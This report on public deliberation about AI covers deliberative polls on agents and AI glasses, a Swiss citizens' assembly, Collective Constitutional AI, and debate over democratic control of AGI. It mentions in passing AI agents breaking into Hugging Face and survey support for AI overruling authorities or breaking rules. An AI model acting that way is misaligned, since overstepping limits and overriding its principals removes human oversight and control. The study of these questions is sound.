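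*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who fits Ball's description. He said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and that it was better than everyone dying. He and Ball could share the same values and disagree only about what is possible. His remark is a forecast, like answers to the UCL survey's question about whether AGI is inevitable, but it can also serve as an excuse for not trying to prevent the outcome.

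Ball rejects the forecast partly because, he argues, people who believed in the consensus five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This resembles Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow institutions. Ball concedes he could be wrong, for instance if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

Values are only part of the November dispute, but they matter more there than in arguments about extinction. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so people argue about whether and how it might happen. But some people would welcome a future in which humans are healthy, rich and no longer in charge, while others would consider it a catastrophe.

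The podcast study has a similar case in the debate about AI companions, where a third of the disagreements were about values, though the sample was small. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion service Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. Andrew Huberman objects to AI in relationships regardless of such figures, because he values real human contact more.

The same problem affects the 2023 forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that its definition of an "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The median years of 2045 and 2450 show when participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force in events, but not whether they thought this would be bad.

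## What people conclude after briefing and discussion

The forecasters and specialists who debated AI for eight weeks in 2023 changed their forecasts very little. Members of the public usually start with less settled opinions, and some of those opinions do change after a few days of reading, discussion and questions to experts. In November 2025, participants at an American and a Swiss event left with a better opinion of AI and also wanted firm limits on what it decides by itself.

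### How a deliberative poll runs

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, used the method to ask 503 people in the United States and India how AI agents should behave. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the project.

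For a poll of this kind, a polling firm surveys a sample that resembles the population, then invites some of those people to the event and pays them for their time. In the Stanford polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, people were randomly assigned to the event or to a control group.

The participants then read a briefing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing used in the forum on AI agents for balance and accuracy.

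Next, participants meet by video in groups of roughly 5 to 12. Stanford's software chairs the meetings instead of a human. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, steps in when somebody is rude and moves the group through the agenda. Each group drafts questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Participants hear the experts' answers and, at the end, take the survey again.

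After briefing and discussion, participants in the forum on AI agents favoured using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, and preferred that agents ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them.

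Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the participants as more open to "agent autonomy" under such conditions. This is a generous use of "autonomy", because an agent that works out a plan and then waits for a person's approval is close to what Karnofsky called a tool in 2012.

### Should AI act without asking?

Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages for that forum. But in the same month, the lab and Meta held a separate deliberative poll with 319 Americans on a product Meta sells, glasses with built-in AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how participants rated three ways of deciding what the glasses capture, before and after the discussion:

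| The glasses should... | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always process the surroundings and decide by themselves what to capture | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| Work out what to capture, but ask the wearer first | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
| Capture only what the wearer tells them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |

Opposition to glasses that act on their own rose by 18 percentage points, but support for them fell by only about 2. The rest of the increase matches the drop in the number of people who had no opinion or were in the middle:

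9.4 (don't know) + 6.4 (in the middle) + 2.2 (support) = 18.0 points.

These are net figures, so some switches in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Still, the discussion seems to have led undecided people to form an opinion more often than it turned supporters into opponents. Among people who gave an opinion, opposition rose from 63% to 76%, or 13 points instead of 18.

Ratings for glasses that ask first hardly moved on average, whereas in the forum on AI agents, a promise to ask for approval reassured people. One likely reason is that glasses can only ask at the right moment if they watch all the time, and participants disliked the constant watching. They worried about bystanders who hadn't agreed to be recorded and about leaks of their own data. An agent that asks before paying for a flight doesn't raise the same problem.

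Participants made exceptions. Some wanted the glasses to start recording by themselves in an emergency, and many accepted constant processing for people with disabilities, for instance to read text aloud to someone with poor sight.

The lab also asked about a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses. The answers were much the same, with 16% favouring glasses that decide for themselves and 83% favouring wearers deciding. Many participants expected the technology to be better at working on its own by then. One said, "There will be settings just like there are with our computer." This participant still saw AI as a tool, one that does more by itself but lets its owner change how it behaves.

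### Who should be responsible

Participants in the glasses poll also rated who should decide how people use the glasses. They rated each answer separately, so they could support several:

| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 59% → 68% | 47% → 49% | 70% → 84% |
| The workplace or school | not asked | 63% → 80% | not asked |
| Governments | 32% → 39% | 30% → 36% | 15% → 15% |
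| Companies | 23% → 24% | 23% → 34% | 15% → 15% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 22% → 20% | 16% → 19% | 16% → 16% |
| Nobody (no rules) | 36% → 24% | 27% → 17% | 47% → 45% |

Discussion made people more supportive of rules on using the glasses outside the home, and of letting whoever is in charge of a place set those rules. Some participants argued that wearers should control how they use the glasses because anyone who misuses them should be held responsible.

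The row for the AI assistant is the most relevant to human control. After a full discussion, between 16% and 20% were still willing to let the assistant decide, and none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. Companies and governments did no better in private settings, so the low figure for the assistant doesn't show that people especially fear putting machines in charge. They may not want anyone else to decide what they do at home.

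### What a control group adds

All these figures compare the same participants before and after the event, so part of each change may come from the news or from having answered the first survey. A control group helps separate these influences from the effect of the event.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, Meta's 2023 Community Forum on how chatbots should behave. The forum consisted of four separate polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and set aside the other 1,502 as controls. Over a weekend in October, 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls answered both surveys without attending.

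In the American poll, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Suppose that the share among American controls had risen from 50% to 52% in the same weeks (these two numbers are made up). The effect of the event would then be the difference between the two changes:

(54.4 − 49.8) − (52 − 50) = 2.6 points,

or little more than half of the rise one would have reported without controls.

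The organisers drew the controls from people who had also said they were interested, which is better than comparing participants with the general public. But random assignment makes two groups comparable only if most people do what they were assigned to do, and just 39% of those invited turned up, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more enthusiasm than filling in a form, so the people who attended were probably keener than the average control.

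The share of participants with a positive view of AI's impact also rose in the other three countries, from 78% to 82% in Brazil, 56% to 61% in Germany and 66% to 75% in Spain. Arguments may not be the only cause. By the second survey, more participants in all four countries had used ChatGPT or something similar, and in the United States the share rose from 60% to 71%. The Annenberg surveys found that people who use AI tend to like it better, so some participants may have come to like chatbots because they tried one for the first time.

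Participants also learned about the faults of chatbots. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. So the briefing did more than promote AI, and people can think better of AI while becoming more aware of its faults.

Another deliberative poll with a control group had a similar result. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the centre that houses the lab, summarises a study by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues on AI in the public sector. Participants discussed whether officials should use AI to decide where refugees live, whom to place in welfare-to-work programmes and which prisoners get parole. After learning more about these cases, they were generally more supportive of using AI in such decisions.

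The 2023 agenda also covered how human a chatbot should seem, including whether it should use emotional cues and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with it. The 2025 polls on AI glasses, held in India as well as the United States, found broad support for AI agents that respond to emotional cues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. Many people apparently want AI that responds to their emotions but still does only what they tell it to.

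### Discussion against the national trend

The lab asked about AI's positive impact in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so its polls can be roughly compared over time. The share of people with a positive view rose after discussion in all ten national samples, from 1 point in South Africa to 12 points in Turkey.

Among Americans, it rose by 9 points after discussion in 2025, from 38.2% to 47.2%. But the figure before discussion was 11.6 points lower than the 49.8% recorded in 2023. That drop is larger than the margin of error of roughly 7 points, and it fits the greater pessimism that ordinary polls found during 2025.

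Even after the briefing and discussion, Americans in 2025 were no more positive than Americans in 2023 had been before theirs. The figure after discussion fell from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025, a drop of 7.2 points, though the lab gives it as 9.7. An event like this can improve its participants' opinions, but a few hundred people are too few to change a national trend.

### Forty citizens in Lausanne

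Participants in the Stanford polls rate proposals that others have written, while a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had to write its own. The AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, and it met over two weekends in November 2025.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a survey on AI. Of these, 177 were willing to give four days to the assembly. These volunteers were more likely than respondents overall to have been through higher education (49% against 44%) and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers therefore drew the final 40 participants by a weighted lottery, which brought the share with higher education down to 38%.

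The participants worked without using AI. On the first day, they heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked to two members of parliament. On the second, they questioned experts and identified eight groups of issues. On the third day they cut these to five, and on the fourth they wrote proposals, editing the text together on a large screen.

The preamble to the participants' 20 proposals contains the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master" and explains that they don't support AI making decisions in their place. They called for limits on AI's ability to decide autonomously and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence".

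The participants seem to have feared people handing over their decisions more than a machine seizing them. The word "dependence" suggests this, although "bad master" sounds like the agent view. The preamble also includes a warning that young people could become dependent on AI, and advice to keep human friends and avoid humanising machines. Similarly, in Pew's 2025 survey, the most common reason for rating AI's risks as high was that AI would erode human abilities.

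The organisers based the preamble on participants' spontaneous remarks at the end, and none of the proposals turns the principle into a rule. The assembly asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The proposal closest to human control was for an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards.

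This is surprising because 63% of the 734 survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI may become too powerful or uncontrollable. More were that concerned about malicious use (81%), fake content (77%) and loss of privacy (65%), but slightly fewer were about job losses (59%), which got a whole chapter of proposals.

Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all the choices, which makes it look like a minor concern. But data protection received 36.4% of the choices, and 68% of respondents chose it. The average respondent must therefore have made 68 / 36.4 ≈ 1.87 choices, and

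21.3% × 1.87 ≈ 40%

of respondents wanted Switzerland to make preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI one of its top two priorities.

The assembly may have written nothing specific about this danger because it had to come up with its own topics, while the survey named the danger in a list. In the study by Moreira and colleagues, too, few people brought up control themselves, but many gave it priority when they saw it as an option. The assembly was also writing for Swiss society and Swiss politicians, who can fund a training course but have little power over a model that a company builds in California. Or the difference could be due to chance, since the assembly had only 40 members and the survey had 734 respondents.

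In an exit survey, 39 participants reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than they had before. There was no control group, so the change may reflect having spent four enjoyable days with friendly scientists.

### Answers from around the world

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asks people in many countries about AI in rounds it calls Global Dialogues. In the sixth round, more than a thousand people answered questions about AI agents. The published summary gives only one set of answers, so it can show what people prefer but not how discussion changes their minds.

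The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that around eight in ten people preferred systems that ask before acting when the stakes are high, such as with money or medical advice, even if asking makes them slower. None of the American polls on this subject mentioned this drawback. The preference for human approval therefore holds at least when the delay is hypothetical, though people may be less patient with a real one.

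Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. Most participants put the main responsibility on the companies that build AI rather than on users or regulators. Some participants in the American glasses poll blamed the wearer, but they were talking about people who misuse a device. Someone can blame the owner for secretly filming a neighbour and the manufacturer for an agent that sends money to the wrong account without contradicting themselves.

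Some people would trust AI much further. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of the year's rounds, found that 28% favoured letting AI overrule the authorities or break existing rules when it calculates that a different course is better. This is one of the few results that show explicit support for giving up human control. But people's answers may depend on whether they imagine an AI overruling a corrupt official or their doctor.

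The same review reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The summary of the sixth round reports 38% for a similar question and describes that result as steady in every round, so the two figures can't describe the same thing. The word "local" may explain part of the gap, and the 38% appears in a passage about North America, so it may not be a worldwide figure.

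Either way, the answers probably reflect opinions of politicians as much as of AI. People ranked elected representatives near the bottom for trust. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Since the companies decide how the chatbots behave, it's hard to see how both opinions can be well founded.

The summary of the sixth round doesn't explain how the Collective Intelligence Project chose its participants, and a reader complained in the comments that they couldn't find the methods. The round also isn't independent of Stanford's forum on AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined the forum as a partner. It helped check the forum's briefing and shared its own findings. If both efforts find that agents should ask first,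 that is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### Letting AI deliberate for us

Deliberation is slow and expensive, so some researchers have wondered whether AI agents could do it on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes a test with 746 people, each of whom had an AI agent that represented their views in a discussion of AI policy. The study compared this with giving input to a single AI model and with taking part in person.

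Most participants preferred to take part themselves. They did rate the agents above the single model, and the agents made up 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. If people had rated the single model 5 out of 10 and taking part themselves 7 (again, made-up numbers), the agents would have scored

5 + 0.68 × 2 ≈ 6.4.

For fairness, the agents made up 82% of the difference.

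That fairness rating may be too high. In the experiments, an agent had more influence on the outcome if its instructions told it to be wordier or less cooperative. Someone who knows how to write such instructions would have more influence than a neighbour who just states an opinion politely. Loud people dominate human meetings too, but a chair can see and interrupt them.

### Nobody put superintelligence on the agenda

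Participants in these events were asked to deliberate on chatbots, glasses, shopping agents and Swiss policy, but not, in any of these events, on whether people will be able to control AI far more capable than they are.

Other deliberations on AI have been just as practical. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on software that helps make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. No title in the Stanford lab's list of its AI events, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, mentions AGI or superintelligence.

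Deliberations on those two subjects seem to be very rare, understandably, since organisers want recommendations that somebody can carry out. A county can act on a recommendation about whether its staff may use a chatbot to answer letters, but not on one about whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

As a result, we don't know whether discussion moves people towards the tool view or the agent view. In the glasses poll, participants moved clearly towards wanting AI to act only on instruction, but people with either view could hold that preference.

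The closest thing to a test of what people conclude after briefing and discussion is the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied. It left most people who were new to the arguments more worried, but the speaker argued for one side, and nobody from the other side got equal time.

A deliberative poll could settle the matter fairly cheaply, since Stanford already has the software and the procedure. The organisers would ask participants before and after the discussion whether future AI will have goals of its own and, separately, whether people will be able to switch it off. The control group would need to answer the same two questions. The panel would need someone who thinks like Yann LeCun and someone who thinks like Eliezer Yudkowsky.

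### Who chooses the question?

The most serious objection to the Stanford polls is that companies that sell AI agents help organise them. These companies would like to know how customers want agents to behave, but have little reason to ask whether they should sell agents at all.

Meta lists two guiding questions for the 2025 forum, "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both presuppose that people will use agents. In the 2024 forum, participants discussed how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences for users", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Participants could say in the discussion that they would rather not have a proactive agent, but the question didn't prompt them to.

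The choice of options can also build in an assumption about control. The statement that glasses should capture only what the wearer directs is reasonable to ask about, but it assumes that the wearer can control the glasses. The 86% who supported it may have doubted this, and the survey gave them no way to say so. The result therefore isn't evidence that people believe AI will remain a tool.

An essay in Tech Policy Press concluded from two earlier forums that people are open to various uses of AI chatbots as long as they are properly informed. That may well be true of the uses discussed, but forums on how to use chatbots are a poor way to measure how many people would prefer to do without them.

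The lab's interests may also matter. In July 2026, it planned to host company leaders and researchers at a symposium on obstacles to adopting AI, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*. People who see slow adoption as a problem may not notice when a briefing makes adoption seem inevitable.

The organisers do have safeguards. Outside groups check the briefing, each proposal comes with arguments for and against, and the experts on the panel disagree with one another. Participants write their own questions for the experts, so they can raise points the briefing left out. Stanford also publishes results that can't have pleased its partner, Meta. After hearing the arguments, only 16% of participants supported glasses that automatically choose what to capture, and 15% thought companies should decide how people use the glasses in private.

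These safeguards work better on what is said in a discussion than on which topics it covers. An expert who checks a briefing on AI glasses will notice a false claim about privacy, but may not think to ask why the briefing is about glasses. The committee that checked the briefing for the glasses poll also supplied many of the experts, so the two groups could easily share blind spots. In 2023, Meta also chose the four countries.

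The problem can also arise when no company is involved. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly, helped pay for it and provided the professor who introduced participants to the subject. The assembly then recommended lasting funding for AI research and development, and named EPFL as an example of where the money could go.

That doesn't prove that anyone steered them. EPFL is the best-known technical university in the region, and 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. They can judge well whether a speaker treated them fairly, but they came to learn about the subject, so they can't easily tell what the speaker left out.

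The Swiss participants chose their own issues and came up with a general limit on what AI may decide, which no one had proposed to them. Stanford could get some of the same benefit by adding to each list a proposal that companies should not build the product at all, and reporting whether support for it rises or falls.

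## Whether public participation has changed AI development

Asking a better question in a deliberation only matters if somebody acts on the answer. Yet a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey found that 60% of UK adults don't feel they have meaningful input on government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*.

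That question was about governments, though companies make most of the decisions about what to build. People with no say in AI may still think that others could change its course. Pollsters don't appear to have asked the public whether that course is fixed. The closest result is UCL's, in which 51% of AI researchers called AGI inevitable.

One way to test the belief is to look for cases in which a company or government acted differently because of what the public told it, rather than only promising to listen.

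### How public statements became training principles

The best-documented case dates from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot.

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the company writes a list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model picks the one of two answers that better fits a principle, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, and the company's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing its values.

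In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let the public write a constitution, the set of principles used to train a language model. Their 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region. But people could join only if they had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. In trial runs without this filter, confused participants submitted off-topic statements. The team thought the filter would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. Hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about it and discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American.

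The organisers used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and participants submitted 1,127.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicate, nonsensical and insulting statements, which left 275. It also removed statements that this kind of training can't put into practice, such as that AI should report illegal activity or that people with a criminal record shouldn't have access to it. That was reasonable for a list of training principles, but it meant that participants could influence how a chatbot answers but not who may use it or whether a company should build it.

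To choose among the 275, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was

P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B),

and a statement needed about 0.723 to get in. Suppose 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one like a statement. If the larger group is twice the size, 86% of all voters agree, but the score is only 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59 and the statement fails. Another statement with 80% and 91% support passes at 0.73, although only 84% of all voters agree with it.

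*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because a minority scattered across both groups could still be outvoted. But the larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one. Since neither probability can be higher than 1, a statement had to win at least 72% of each group.

Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and kept the 95 public ideas with the most agreement, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of familiar length. If the company's constitution had been longer, they would have included less popular public ideas.

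Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them, including "AI should not give advice" and "AI should have emotion". Others failed because they divided the groups, including one that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should do the reverse. Consensus rules like this one favour statements that few people could object to, so they exclude the hardest questions.

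Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and three statements about racism and discrimination became one. Merging kept an idea from counting more than once when several people had submitted it. It also discarded some information about what people cared about most, and Anthropic wrote that it wasn't sure it had made the right choice.

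### What changed in the model

About half the ideas in the public constitution were already in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, and compared them:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
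|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo points, a scale from chess that converts into a chance of winning. A 22-point lead means that raters would prefer that model's answer about

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53%

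of the time, so even the one statistically significant difference in the table is tiny.

The public's model scored as less biased on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". All nine scores come from the same pair of models, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, and a second training run might have given a different gap.

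The two models also answered some questions differently. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model more often declined to give political opinions. Both patterns fit a constitution that stresses objectivity.

None of this measures whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had yet checked whether models follow each individual principle. Huang and colleagues found that their model tended to agree when they showed it one of the public's principles, but a model that agrees with a principle can still break it. They also used the same practice prompts for both models, which Anthropic considers a likely mistake because some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts.

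### What companies did with the results

The experiment changed the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic added one principle from the public process, which told Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, according to its *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023.

This influence is real and came only about five months after the experiment's publication, but it is very small. If half of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, the company adopted one of nearly fifty. That idea was easy to adopt because it did not reduce performance and few customers would object to it.

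In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole list with a new constitution, a long document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules (Fortune, 2026). While writing it, Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and it plans to consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology again. The announcement mentions no new process for consulting the general public.

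The new constitution gives the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Most Americans in the polls would approve, but that doesn't show that their opinion was the reason, since a company might have written the same thing without seeing a poll.

OpenAI paid outside teams to test methods of democratic input. One team, vTaiwan, found at least 70% agreement on 307 of the 389 statements people proposed for a global agenda on AI. When a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. The rate of consensus therefore depends heavily on the question, and people agree easily on broad priorities. These projects showed that the methods could work, but they do not appear to have led to any specific change in an OpenAI product.

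In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted "much more broad public input" in future and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. It has partly followed through. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't.

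Members of the public therefore changed OpenAI's written rules, but it is harder to establish whether they changed its models. OpenAI would have to train on the new text and then test for a difference, as Huang and colleagues did. Broad agreement is also a limited endorsement, because people were reacting to rules the company had already written, and someone who agrees with how a chatbot should answer may still object to what the company builds next. OpenAI has since made another promise, saying that it is investing in such methods to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

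The companies in the 2025 Stanford forum on AI agents have made the vaguest commitments. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results underscored the importance of what Cohere was already focusing on. Rob Sherman of Meta said the forum showed how companies and researchers can work together. Neither named anything their company would now do differently. The lab promised to hold a second forum with more companies in 2026.

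Pineau may be right that the public shares Cohere's priorities. But if a company announces only the results that support its existing plans, nobody can tell whether it would have taken contrary results into account. Companies could address this by writing down beforehand which decision a forum will inform and what result would change that decision.

### From public opinion to law

Governments can compel companies to act, so the political route could matter more than any of these programmes. Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York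 RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws are close to what voters say they want. Quinnipiac found that most Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. But majorities across the country want regulation and only a few states have passed such laws, so national opinion can't explain why these three acted. Party may explain more, since Democrats govern all three states, and the Annenberg survey found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think government has done too little to regulate AI. Even so, legislators may have been following their own convictions, advisers or campaign groups rather than voters.

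California's law was in force six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident is not a rival explanation for the law. It does explain a later lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A state can bring such a case regardless of what polls show.

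AI leaders also ask for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to its own advantage. If Congress passed a similar plan, it would be very hard to tell whether lawmakers had listened to voters or to Anthropic, since both want testing.

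The November 2026 elections don't settle whether public participation has changed AI development. Nieman Lab (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* that such spending was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024, but this isn't evidence that anyone based their vote on AI policy. The Democrats won, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and few voters in The Argument's poll that summer had named AI as a top issue. If the elections did affect AI development, it was most likely through data centres, because opposition to them had grown quickly and local politicians can block them.

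President Trump's statements changed that autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. But on November 19, after the elections, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

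Public opinion could have contributed to Trump's softer tone, though that is not yet a change in policy. More than half of Republicans in AP-NORC's September poll thought AI was developing too fast, which gave him a reason to respond before the election. He returned to a harder line after the vote, which is consistent with this explanation, although he was also speaking to a different audience. The summer's incidents and the appeals from AI leaders in September would explain the timing of the softer tone equally well.

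Researchers could get better evidence by sending a random half of a state's legislators poll results from their own districts and checking whether they vote differently from the rest. Without a study like this, the evidence on the political route shows only that some laws agree with public opinion.

According to *California Writes Public Deliberation Into Law*, a new law also aims to make permanent Engaged California, the first public deliberation programme run by an American state. A permanent programme could hold discussions about AI without waiting for a company to pay for them.

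### Should the public decide whether to build AGI?

All of these programmes ask people how AI should behave. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that democracies should first decide whether to pursue AGI at all. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI could reshape economies and politics more than any earlier invention. In a democracy, they say, the people are supposed to govern together, but a few people at a few companies are now making the choice about AGI for everyone. They deny that AGI is inevitable and point to human cloning, which societies have chosen to hold back.

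The comparison between AGI and human cloning is weaker than its proponents need, because few companies stood to earn billions from cloning people and nobody could release the technology as an app. Cloning does show that a possible technology isn't inevitable, which is enough to answer someone who thinks voting on AGI is pointless, but it doesn't show that stopping AGI would be easy.

Another objection is that nobody voted on electricity or the internet, and that elected governments can already restrict AI. On this view, a parliament that passes no law has made a democratic decision to let companies continue. Lazar and Pascal would call that a choice made "passively, by default". Whether a default counts as consent depends partly on whether voters know they are making a choice, and most seldom think about AI.

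Lazar and Pascal welcome experiments like Anthropic's, but argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts input also decides where it is welcome. They expect investors to prevail when tens of billions of dollars depend on a decision, such as which data to train on. They propose democratic oversight of private companies and an AI "public option", a research programme that serves only the public interest. In their view, the US government's existing research resource would need to be at least ten times more ambitious.

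The second half of their argument applies even if AI remains a perfectly obedient tool. An AI that is better than people at every mental task will also be better at drafting and enforcing rules. People will be tempted to hand it those jobs, then to let it choose which problems to work on, and finally to let it set society's priorities. Decades of research on automation suggest that people who supervise a reliable machine stop paying attention, so they may not use an off switch even if it works.

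That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the tool view settles the question of control. The belief that people will be *able* to switch AI off leaves open whether they will want to, and which people will have that ability. It also anticipated by almost three years the November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI.

A decision about AGI would affect people in every country, which a national vote can't represent. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five ways to involve them:

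- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly meets on AI;
- many local dialogues take place around the world;
- people contribute through an online process that combines their views;
- deliberations on other subjects add AI to their agenda.

These options differ most in who has to listen. Ministers hear from a panel attached to a summit, but only on the summit's topic. No government has to reply to an independent assembly, though the assembly is free to ask whether anyone should build AGI.

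A global assembly would also separate votes from power. If 100 members represented the world by population, only about four would be American, since

100 × 0.34 billion / 8.2 billion ≈ 4.

The assembly would be fair to the people AI affects, but it would have little power over AI developers because American law governs most of the leading AI companies.

### What should an assembly decide?

Even supporters of citizens' assemblies see limits. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to setting out a society's values, including how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly can set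 the limits of their powers in advance.

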